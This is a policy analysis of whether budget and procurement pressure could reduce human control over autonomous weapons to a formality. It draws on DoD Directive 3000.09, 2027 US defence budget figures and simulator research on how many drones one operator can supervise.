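# Will Budget Pressure Hollow Out Human Control Requirements for Lethal Force?

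## The two arguments and the terms they turn on

Human control requirements are rules that keep people, rather than software, responsible for decisions to use lethal force. They apply mainly to weapons that can find, follow or attack a target with some independence, such as armed drones, homing missiles and air defence systems. The United States published the first detailed national policy of this kind in 2012, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the phrase. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, Britain's equivalent is "appropriate human oversight"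 and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

None of these phrases contains a number, and operators cost money. If a force buys many more drones without hiring in proportion, each operator ends up with more of them. This is usually expressed as the operator-to-vehicle ratio, where 1:10 means one operator for ten vehicles and raising the ratio means more vehicles per operator. Some critics expect the result to be nominal control, in which the force meets the rule on paper but the operator lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. Defenders answer that the rules set a floor, a minimum that budget decisions cannot lower.

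### What it means to supervise a weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense sorts weapons by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still handle tasks such as tracking, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and steering to the point of impact, so a "fire and forget" missile can belong in this category. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset that allows a person to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

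A weapon's category decides how much scrutiny it gets. Autonomous weapons generally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones by firing at objects rather than people.

A second distinction is between supervision by consent, where the machine acts only when a person approves, and supervision by exception, where it acts unless a person objects. When the operator is overloaded, the error under consent is to hold fire, and under exception it is to shoot. A commander who is short of operators and keeps losing targets because requests go unanswered has an obvious reason to move from consent to exception.

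Moving a weapon from the semi-autonomous to the autonomous class may need no new hardware. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who can intervene in a mission that the drone could otherwise complete alone. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Such a drone stays in the semi-autonomous class because of a procedure, backed by a design choice. The directive guards against an unannounced switch by counting any weapon built with both modes as autonomous for senior approval.

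The Pentagon already expects this change. In its guidance on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, it predicts a shift from systems in which a human initiates action to systems in which AI initiates it "with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The passage appears in a chapter on the future and does not authorise any weapon. Asked about the passage, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

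### The hollowing argument

Set out step by step, the case that supervision will become nominal runs like this:

1. Operators are expensive to train and pay, or a force cannot recruit enough of them.
2. Forces want many more vehicles than they have now.
3. Each operator therefore gets more vehicles.
4. More vehicles bring more decisions into the same hour, so each decision gets less time.
5. Below some amount of time a person can no longer check what the machine presents, and approval becomes a formality.
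6. Nobody has to amend the rule along the way, because it specifies neither a number of vehicles nor a minimum time. The text stays the same.

The US military clearly wants more vehicles. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon on 30 September 2026 to lay out a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The next day, the Army issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems. But the guidance also expands the career fields for people who work with unmanned systems, and if the Army hired people as fast as it bought vehicles, the third step of the argument would fail.

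In a simple model, giving an operator more vehicles leaves less time for each decision. If an operator has *n* vehicles, each vehicle raises *d* decisions an hour, and the operator does nothing else, each decision gets at most 3,600/(*n* × *d*) seconds on average. At an invented rate of six decisions an hour per vehicle, that is ten minutes at a ratio of one operator to one vehicle, one minute at 1:10 and twenty seconds at 1:30. The ratio at which the quality of judgment becomes unacceptable has to be found empirically. Researchers study this as fan-out, the largest number of vehicles one person can handle at an accepted standard.

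Most published critics focus on the directive's wording rather than the budget. Human Rights Watch, writing with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. It also notes that officials can waive the senior review, and that the 2023 revision uses "sufficient confidence" in places where the older text used "ensure". Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, argues that the revision seems designed to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal. These arguments support the last step, that the rule can stay the same while practice changes. Human Rights Watch makes no claim about operator ratios, and its objections would apply even if every drone had its own crew.

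The Australian officer's essay in The Cove comes closest to arguing for the steps about time. It opens with a commander who has ninety seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike recommended by an AI system, and a legal adviser who has thirty of those seconds to give advice. The officer objects that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for this decision, so each commander has to invent a procedure while making it.

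A rival account is that governments could weaken control by simply rewriting the rules. Just Security reports that a 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays a Washington Post report that in Geneva that September, American and Russian diplomats struck from a UN text a provision requiring a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The Post relied on three people familiar with the negotiations, and the text is still a draft. Such open changes would worry the same critics, but unlike hollowing by budget, they would leave a public trace.

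### The reply

Defenders of the existing system can answer in the same form:

1. A military may not field a weapon unless its commanders and operators can exercise judgment over its use.
2. Tests, training and, for most autonomous weapons, senior review must establish this for the weapon as the force intends to use it.
3. Lawyers must separately find the weapon consistent with the law of war.
4. People who order or carry out an unlawful attack answer for it, which gives them a reason to reject a workload under which they cannot judge.
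5. A ratio that leaves operators unable to judge is therefore one that the force cannot properly field. It has to buy fewer vehicles, train more people or redesign the system.

The Pentagon is the main advocate. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023) that the directive exists so that the department can develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully. The liability step appears in a 2026 statement to NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), in which an official placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on "the human operator and the chain of command". Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review, defended the policy's record in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

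Horowitz confirmed on the same occasion that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. Both sides can cite this as support. It may mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, as congressional researchers explained it, or that the requirement did not cover the weapons the department was pursuing. The Pentagon declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons with DefenseScoop the following year, so outsiders could not tell whether the revised review process had stopped any.

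Officials also tend to describe the rule as stricter than it is. The statement to NOTUS cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that a human operator has always been "in the loop". An Army colonel made a similar claim in 2021, and *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called him simply wrong. The 2023 text still allows weapons that choose their own targets to be approved. The reply is sounder when it rests on the directive's requirement for human judgment, because the directive does not require a person to approve every engagement.

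The outcome then depends on whether approving a weapon also fixes the conditions under which people use it. If reviewers approve a drone based on trials with one operator for every two vehicles, and a later budget funds only one for every twelve, the original approval no longer protects anyone unless the military is required to review the drone again.

### Four kinds of floor

A floor can take four forms, and money presses on each of them differently.

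The simplest kind of requirement is a *number*, such as a limit on vehicles per operator or a minimum shift size. Anyone can check it, and a commander who breaks it knows he has. But it is crude, because the same number applies to a quiet patrol and a mass attack.

A *performance standard* specifies what operators must be able to do but not how the weapon is staffed. For weapons that go to senior review, officials must verify before fielding that interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. In principle, such a standard measures whether operators can exercise that judgment, but it is only as reliable as the test used to verify it. A crew could pass a trial at low tempo and still be overwhelmed in a real attack.

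A *required review* means that someone must examine the force before it goes ahead. It doesn't guarantee a particular outcome, so it depends on reviewers having the time and independence to refuse. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the American senior review in cases of urgent military need. Deadlines can also weaken a review without removing it. A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be plenty of time for a familiar jammer but far too little for a new interceptor that picks its own targets.

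*Liability* works by punishing or blaming people after an unlawful attack, so it constrains budgets only if the people who set them fear it. That link looks weak because the operator and the commander on duty are the most likely to be held responsible for a bad strike, and neither of them chose the ratio. The Cove describes commanders who are responsible for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed" and cannot fully audit.

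### A test for nominal control

Control is nominal if the person fails any one of three conditions.

- **Time.** At the tempo of real operations, the person can take in the case and reach a different answer from the machine's. Work that others did earlier counts. In The Cove's scene the ninety seconds come after a partner's intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours studying the target, which makes the short window less alarming than it sounds, provided that somebody in those sixteen hours questioned the result.
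- **Information.** The person has some ground for finding the machine wrong that does not come from the machine itself. The essay proposes that legal advisers ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence held "independent of the AI", which is this condition put as a question.
- **Authority.** The person can refuse, the weapon obeys in time, and refusing does not cost so much that nobody does it. The counter-drone memorandum shows how the cost can rise without any change in the rules on use: a rejected request must carry a signed explanation and go up to a joint task force. It governs requests to use counter-drone systems, not an operator's decision to fire, but the same incentive could reach the console.

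Operators who rarely refuse a machine's recommendations may be approving them without scrutiny, or the machine may usually be right. A better test of their scrutiny is to insert known errors among the recommendations and count how many the operators catch.

The best-known case is Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the military relied heavily on AI-generated target lists. According to The Cove, officers reportedly approved recommendations after about twenty seconds and treated the system's output as equal to human analysis. The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems aid human analysts and do not replace them, and it rejected the published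 figures as baseless.

If the officers are right, approval fails the conditions of both time and information, since twenty seconds is too short to check a person's file and treating the output as finished analysis means no one checked it earlier. The military's account is that analysts did the substantive review elsewhere, in which case approval might well pass the test. The Cove argues that a written procedure is needed whichever account is right, and whether the window was 20 seconds or 200. That is right about procedure, but the difference between 20 and 200 seconds could decide whether approval meets the condition of time. The episode is also weak evidence about drone crews, because the pressure came from the number of proposed targets and no one was flying a larger fleet.

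### When one decision covers many vehicles

The hollowing argument has a gap at its fourth step, because more vehicles need not bring more decisions. An officer who sends twenty drones against one column of tanks makes one decision, much like an artillery commander who orders twenty guns to fire at one position. If each decision covers *k* vehicles, the operator has 3,600 × *k*/(*n* × *d*) seconds to make it. At the invented rate used earlier, an operator with thirty vehicles has 20 seconds per decision when every vehicle needs its own, and 200 seconds when one decision covers ten. A high ratio of vehicles to operators therefore does not by itself show that anyone has lost control.

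American policy accepts the principle within limits. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class, such as one model of tank wherever it appears, does not qualify. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful strike that followed.

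The objection therefore holds only as long as the facts behind the single decision do. When twenty drones strike the column the officer saw, they are carrying out a human judgment. Once the drones disperse and each must determine whether the vehicle in front of it belonged to that column, there are up to twenty new judgments to make. The ratio is still one operator to twenty drones, but either the operator finds time for those judgments or the machines make them alone.

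## What budgets and procurement plans ask of operators

"Budget pressure" can mean too little money overall, a rising cost per service member, or a limit on end strength, the number of people a force may have. A military can avoid one of these and still face another. US plans for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, increase funding very quickly but personnel slowly.

### Money, pay and headcount

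The pressure on operators does not come from a shortage of total spending. The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion, which is 44% more than the amount enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that about 52% of the request would buy munitions, planes, tanks and ships, according to the Department of War's *$1.5 Trillion Budget Request Prioritizes Service Members, Modernization*. Some parts of the Pentagon have shrunk, including the offices that test weapons, but the buyers of hardware are not short of money.

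The fear that personnel costs would crowd out the rest of the defence budget dates from a period when analysts expected flat budgets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why People Cost*, Todd Harrison, then at the Center for Budgetary and Strategic Assessments, warned that personnel costs were growing by 4.2% a year and would consume the whole defence budget by 2039 if the total stayed flat. He did not expect that to happen, but he praised the Pentagon for trying to cut both personnel numbers and compensation. The total did not stay flat, and the 2027 request for military personnel is $205.1 billion, or about 14% of the total request, according to a Congressional Research Service paper on pay.

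Each service member keeps getting more expensive. The same Congressional Research Service paper cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that compensation per member in the 2026 budget was 4.1 times its 1970 level, after inflation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft 2027 bill (2026) has $56.1 billion for the active Army's personnel account, or about $120,000 for each of the 469,000 soldiers the Army has requested. The Navy's account comes to almost the same amount per sailor. These accounts cover pay, allowances, moves and retirement contributions, and the Army's also pays for cadets, so the figure is approximate. It leaves out the cost of training an operator.

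The Pentagon wants to raise basic pay by an average of 6.2%, while Senate appropriators would fund 3.6%. The Pentagon also plans to spend less on incentives and relocation, according to Federal News Network's *DoD seeks to boost pay while cutting incentives, relocation funds in 2027* (2026). If drone units depend on bonuses to keep trained people, the cuts would make operators scarcer.

End strength, the authorised number of troops, is the tightest of the three limits. Congress sets it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the Pentagon asked to raise the active force from 1,302,800 to 1,342,900, an increase of about 3%. The House passed that figure, and the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted it. Even at that level, the active force would be about 90,000 smaller than the one Congress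 authorised for 2011.

The Army would get 15,000 of the new posts, mostly for air defence, artillery, cyber operations and defence against drones. The Air Force, which flies the largest American drones, would get 8,900, but the Congressional Research Service found no explanation for its increase. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the new airmen, if any, would operate uncrewed aircraft.

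A higher ceiling also does not guarantee recruits. The Army, Navy and Air Force all missed their recruiting goals in 2023, according to Task & Purpose's *The US military wants to add 44,500 additional troops next year*, and the Senate committee called the Pentagon's proposed ceilings for 2024 unreachable and recommended lower ones. Recruiting has since recovered, and the services averaged 103% of their goals in fiscal 2025, according to Military Times' *US military to expand by more than 30,000 troops this year* (2026). So the shortage of people persists but is milder than it was three years earlier, and the request does not require anyone to cut drone crews.

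Headcount is a constraint because it would grow much more slowly than spending on hardware. Personnel spending would rise by about 4% and the active force by 3%, while the Pentagon says spending on drones and defences against them would triple over the same year.

### From Replicator to the 2027 request

The push for large numbers of cheap drones began in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems by August 2025. The Pentagon missed that target. Attritable systems are cheap enough that a force accepts losing them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) describes the systems as intended particularly for the Pacific.

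DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, relays a November 2025 Washington Times review, which concluded that Replicator "seems to have fielded only hundreds, not thousands" by the deadline. The Pentagon kept the exact number classified, so no published count confirms the shortfall. As reported, the goal set a number of vehicles but no ratio of vehicles to operators. With hundreds of vehicles instead of the thousands it expected, the military also had little reason to assign more of them to each operator.

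The Pentagon then moved Replicator's whole portfolio to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, under Special Operations Command. (Some documents call it the Defense Autonomous Working Group.) Hurst described DAWG as a "pathfinder" whose staff work with companies and test "orchestration tools for autonomy" (software for coordinating uncrewed systems). Its 2026 budget was $225.9 million. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

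Several figures for drone spending are in circulation because officials and reporters count different things:

- **$53.6 billion** is the part of the drone request that needs special legislation. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes it as money to expand drone production.
- **$54.6 billion** is the full request for DAWG. If the two figures cover the same programme, only about $1 billion sits in the regular budget.
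- **Over $74 billion** is the Pentagon's figure for drones and counter-drone systems together, which it presents under the heading "Drone Dominance". DefenseScoop (2026) reported it as more than $70 billion.

The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), written by the law firm Holland & Knight, assigns the $53.6 billion to the Drone Dominance initiative, while press reports assign nearly the same sum to DAWG. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* describes the DAWG money as covering procurement, research, training and sustainment across the services, so an unknown part of it could pay to prepare operators.

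### What Congress has done with the $53.6 billion

The Pentagon placed the $53.6 billion in a $350 billion "mandatory" request, separate from the annual defence bill. The plan was for Congress to pass the request through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Hurst said the department used this route for one-time increases and to gain flexibility over when it commits the money.

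By mid-November 2026 Congress had not enacted the request. The House narrowly passed a budget resolution in July, but it covered $60 billion for urgent needs arising from the conflict with Iran and left the larger request for later. The Senate had not taken up a resolution. Republicans, who favoured the request, were about to lose both chambers to the Democrats, although Senate Republicans reportedly agreed on 10 November to urge passage before the new Congress met. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, and Holland & Knight considered a full-year stopgap a distinct possibility.

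Appropriators in both chambers disliked the method. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated". In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee objected that one-time infusions of cash would not by themselves produce lasting progress, and added that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

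In its response, released on 16 November, the Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into the annual bill, but little of that went to drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, which is less than 6% of the $53.6 billion. The bill is still a committee proposal.

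Drones and operators draw on different kinds of money, because a drone is a one-time purchase and an operator costs roughly the same amount every year. If the reconciliation bill passes, the Pentagon could buy vehicles in a one-year surge while its workforce grows by 3%, and the pressure to assign more vehicles to each operator would be strong. If Congress settles near the Senate committee's figure, most of those vehicles will not arrive. The 40,100 extra troops requested for 2027 are more likely to arrive than the drones, since the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee agree on them.

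### A new command and new careers

The Pentagon is reorganising on the assumption that the drones will arrive. In July 2026 Hegseth created a manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's top leadership (Williams, Defense One, 2026, *Under new management*). He followed this with a plan for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer is to lead. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

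Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule. A memorandum of 30 November set these dates:

- by 4 December 2026, direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics (a rating is a Navy enlisted occupation);
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers over acquisition and other functions;
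- by 7 January 2027, nominate the first permanent commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability.

The December instruction on careers is the one relevant to staffing. When drone operation is an extra duty, a commander can assign a soldier more vehicles without anybody counting posts. A career field normally comes with a training course, a promotion path and a number of positions to fill, which gives the services a basis for requesting more operators. The instruction is evidence against the idea that the Pentagon plans to run its new fleets without new people. But the milestones Vincent reports don't include a number of posts or a ratio of operators to vehicles, and a service could create a robotics career and then assign few people to it.

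### Whether buying thousands of drones forces the ratio up

People often take a large purchase of vehicles as proof that each operator will have to handle many of them. A force with 10,000 vehicles would need 30,000 people at three per vehicle, but only 1,000 operators if each handled ten vehicles. With a difference of 29,000 people, planners would seem to have no real choice.

However, the calculation assumes that all 10,000 fly at once. What determines the number of people on duty is how many vehicles are in use at the same moment:

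people on duty = vehicles in use at once × people per vehicle

A force that flies 1,000 drones at a time from the same stock needs 3,000 people at three per drone. Expendable drones can lower the number much further because they are used up like ammunition, and a crew that loses one launches the next. If a force uses 100 a day and each three-person crew flies five in turn, it needs 20 crews, or 60 people, and the stock of 10,000 lasts 100 days.

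| How the force uses its 10,000 vehicles | In use at once | People at three per vehicle | Operators at 1:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the same time | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| In waves of 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 100 expendable drones a day, five per crew in turn | 20 | 60 | 2 |

These cases are invented and simplified. Patrols that run day and night need several shifts, so keeping 10,000 drones permanently in the air with three-person crews would take 90,000 people on three shifts. The comparison between columns also mixes two changes. Going from three people per vehicle to one person per ten vehicles cuts staffing by a factor of thirty, of which a factor of three comes from shrinking the crew and a factor of ten from giving each operator more vehicles. If the other two crew members load, launch and repair drones, software that lets one person steer ten does not remove their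 work.

So a target for total purchases commits a force to more drones per operator only if it also plans to use a large share of the drones at once. The Pentagon does want some simultaneous use. Fox News describes a doctrine built on coordinated swarms that could make an enemy track dozens or even hundreds of targets at once. The pressure on operators would come from the size of those swarms, which a budget line does not show. A budget for 10,000 drones is compatible with one operator for each drone in the air or one for every fifty.

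The same example shows why money alone is a weak explanation. At about $120,000 each, 30,000 people would cost $3.6 billion a year, or about 7% of the $53.6 billion request. That substantial cost would recur every year after the drones had been paid for, but a department seeking a 44% increase could find the money. Finding the people is harder. On a single shift, the crews would take up three-quarters of the requested increase in the active force, and the Army has already promised most of its share of that increase to other work.

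Pentagon accounting also makes the problem easy to overlook. The Congressional Research Service warns that the figures in its survey of the 2027 weapons requests may leave out the cost of the personnel who operate the systems. A lawmaker can therefore compare the prices of two drones without seeing that one needs three people to operate it and the other needs one.

### A plan that does state a ratio

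The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, are an exception. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, gave a planning figure of 1,000, assuming two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 existing F-35s.

This plan adds vehicles without adding any operators in the air. Each of the 500 fighter pilots would direct two drones while also flying. If the Air Force later doubled the ratio to 1:4, the same pilots would direct 2,000 drones. The ratio follows from the size of the purchase because the plan ties every drone to a cockpit. For the cheap drones that DAWG is to buy, nothing similar ties the number of vehicles to the number of operators.

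Kendall offered the figure of two aircraft per fighter as an assumption for planning bases, training and support, not as a limit on what a pilot may handle. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.58 billion for the aircraft, all of it in the regular budget, and the Congressional Research Service lists no quantity beside the money. The Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise the full amount and its House counterpart $2.44 billion, while House appropriators would provide $2.54 billion. Without a number of aircraft, neither the request nor these small differences in funding show whether the Air Force still expects two per fighter.

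Publishing the ratio of drones to pilots makes oversight easier. If the Air Force moves from two drones per pilot to five, Congress and outside researchers can see the change and ask what tests justified it. A military that never announced a ratio for its small drones could make the same move without outsiders noticing.

### Why officials say they want more drones

In their statements on the 2027 budget, officials emphasise hiring more people to use more equipment. The Pentagon said in its budget release, reprinted in MilitarySpot's *DoW Releases the President's FY27 Budget*, that the larger force "will provide the manpower we need to employ new and expanded capabilities". If a wish to save on salaries were driving the purchases, officials might be expected to mention it.

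Hegseth argued for the new command by pointing to the number of weapons needed. "Today we need both quality and quantity," he said, in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The report mentions no saving in manpower. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which refers to the price of weapons. A defender who fires an expensive interceptor at a cheap drone loses money each time, which officials described to Fox News as a "math problem". Cost is plainly a motive for buying cheap drones, but it doesn't follow that the cost of operators is a motive for having each one oversee more weapons.

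The evidence that the Pentagon also wants higher ratios is more indirect. Fox News reports that its programmes aim to let a single operator direct several systems at once, but this is the reporter's wording, and the passage doesn't attribute to any official the view that fewer people should do the work. Hurst's remark about orchestration tools also suggests this aim, since software that coordinates vehicles makes high ratios possible. Neither statement makes clear whether the purpose is to use fewer people or to attack with more drones than the available people could fly individually. The Air Force has openly sought to use fewer people before, when it projected that multi-aircraft control, in which one crew flies several aircraft, would reduce the number of pilots its drones needed.

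Whether a bigger budget would ease the pressure to assign more drones to each operator depends on why the Pentagon is doing it. If the aim is to save on pay, more money would help, and the sums involved suggest the Pentagon could afford the extra operators. If the aim is to fly more drones than it has operators for, more money makes the pressure worse, because Congress can pay for drones much faster than the services can recruit and train operators.

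## What models and simulator experiments say about one operator with many vehicles

A force that buys drones faster than it trains operators has to decide how many drones to give each operator. Researchers have studied that number, called the fan-out, since the early 2000s. Most worked in simulators, and many were studying unmanned vehicles in general, not weapons.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with how long an operator can ignore a robot. After an instruction, a robot performs well for a while and then gets worse, perhaps because it drifts off course or meets an obstacle. The time until its performance drops below a chosen minimum is the neglect time, NT. The operator must then spend some time putting it right, the interaction time, IT. (Olsen and Goodrich speak of interaction "effort", because most of the work is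 thinking and is hard to time.)

One full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the robot occupies the operator for IT of it. Each robot therefore takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. The operator has no time left when these fractions add up to one, which gives the fan-out, FO:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, it takes up a fifth of the operator's time, and the fan-out, or number of such drones one operator can handle, is 8/2 + 1 = 5.

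An engineer can raise that number by making the drone more independent or the interface quicker. If the drone could fly alone for 18 minutes, the fan-out would be 10. A commander could get the same result without improving either, by accepting a lower minimum level of performance. If a drone performs well alone for 8 minutes and tolerably for 18, its fan-out doubles when the standard drops from good to tolerable. A budget office that wants a higher ratio therefore has an incentive to argue for a lower standard, and a fan-out figure means little without the standard used to calculate it.

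The choice of measure matters as much. For an assault, Olsen and Goodrich suggest counting targets destroyed and losses taken. A fan-out based on those counts is the number of drones with which one person does the most damage at acceptable losses. The number with which the same person can still tell a lawful target from an unlawful one may be much lower.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the fleet. The operator has to pick the robot that most needs help, work out its situation, plan a response and convey it. Olsen and Goodrich think working out each new situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If switching between drones lengthens the interaction from 2 minutes to 3, the fan-out in the example falls from 5 to about 3.7.

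Software can choose what the operator looks at, but it makes its own errors. Olsen and Goodrich describe a security guard whose system shows the cameras with the most movement, so in a windstorm the guard watches trees. In a drone force, similar software would determine which possible targets a person examines carefully and which wait at the bottom of the list.

### Why waiting lowers the number

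A fan-out of five is a best case, because it works only if each drone needs help at the moment the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice two drones need help at once and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Waiting lowers the fan-out because a drone performs below the minimum while it waits for help, just as it does while the operator works on it. If each drone in the example waits 2 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 5 to 8/4 + 1 = 3. Drones wait mainly because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem.

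Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulator in which one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Nine of the twelve participants were active-duty officers or members of a reserve officer training programme, and none had flown drones in operations. After up to two hours of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with thirteen.

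The computer gave four levels of help, and three people tried each. At the lowest level, it showed the schedule as a text table. At the highest, it armed and fired the weapons itself whenever the simulated rules of engagement allowed, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action.

Most of the delay came from problems the operator had not noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with a drone and 35 seconds for queueing. Operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the version. The group with the veto had the smallest fall.

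More help did not always reduce delay. One version predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

With only three people per version, the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. They also describe the corrected formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control. The reason for the delays carries over best, because under management by exception the weapon fires if the operator fails to notice a warning.

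The group with the veto had the task closest to supervising a lethal weapon, but Cummings and Mitchell analysed waiting times, not whether people vetoed the right shots.

### When the interaction is a decision to strike

For lethal force, the interaction that matters most is the check of a possible target. Suppose, for illustration, that each drone reports a possible target every 30 minutes and a proper check takes 3 minutes. Each drone then takes up 3/30, or 0.1, of the operator's time, a share called the operator's utilisation. The fan-out formula gives a limit of ten drones, since each drone can go 27 minutes between 3-minute checks, and 27/3 + 1 = 10.

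Ten drones are too many for one operator in practice. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. If each drone takes up 10% of an operator's time, the operator reaches that limit with seven.

The table shows how the load grows. The waiting times come from a standard queueing formula and apply if targets turn up at random and every check takes exactly 3 minutes.

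| Drones per operator | Possible targets an hour | Utilisation | Average wait before a check starts | Most time per target if all get a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40% | 1 minute | 7.5 minutes |
| 7 | 14 | 70% | 3.5 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| 9 | 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | keeps growing | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 200% | keeps growing | 90 seconds |

When an operator goes from seven drones to nine, the average wait almost quadruples, even though the operator still has enough time in theory. A truck that stops at a crossroads for ten minutes would then often be gone before anyone looked at it.

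With twenty drones, an operator who insists on 3-minute checks gets through only 20 of the 40 possible targets in an hour. That keeps human control intact, but the force loses half its opportunities. The operator could instead cut each check to 90 seconds, or to about 63 seconds to stay below 70% utilisation. Or the commander could switch to management by exception, and the weapons would engage the targets that nobody had time to look at. The arithmetic does not determine which of these happens, but a force under pressure to justify buying the drones is unlikely to keep the 3-minute checks and leave half their capacity unused.

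Better autopilots do not help much here. They let a drone fly unattended for longer, but a person still needs time to compare the evidence with what else is known about the place. Software can shorten this check by doing more of the comparison, but the operator then has less independent basis for finding the machine wrong, and having that basis was one of the conditions for real control.

The limit of seven also depends on the rate of targets. On a quiet patrol where each drone finds one possible target every two hours, 28 drones would bring the operator to 70%. In a battle where each finds one every five minutes, a single drone would take up 60% of the operator's time and a second would be too many. A limit on utilisation would adjust to both conditions, unlike a fixed maximum ratio, but a force would have to measure utilisation during operations, and commanders would have to be willing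 to ground drones when it rose too high.

An hourly average can hide the problem too. If seven drones all find something in the same minute, the last target waits 18 minutes to be checked.

### What operators managed in simulators

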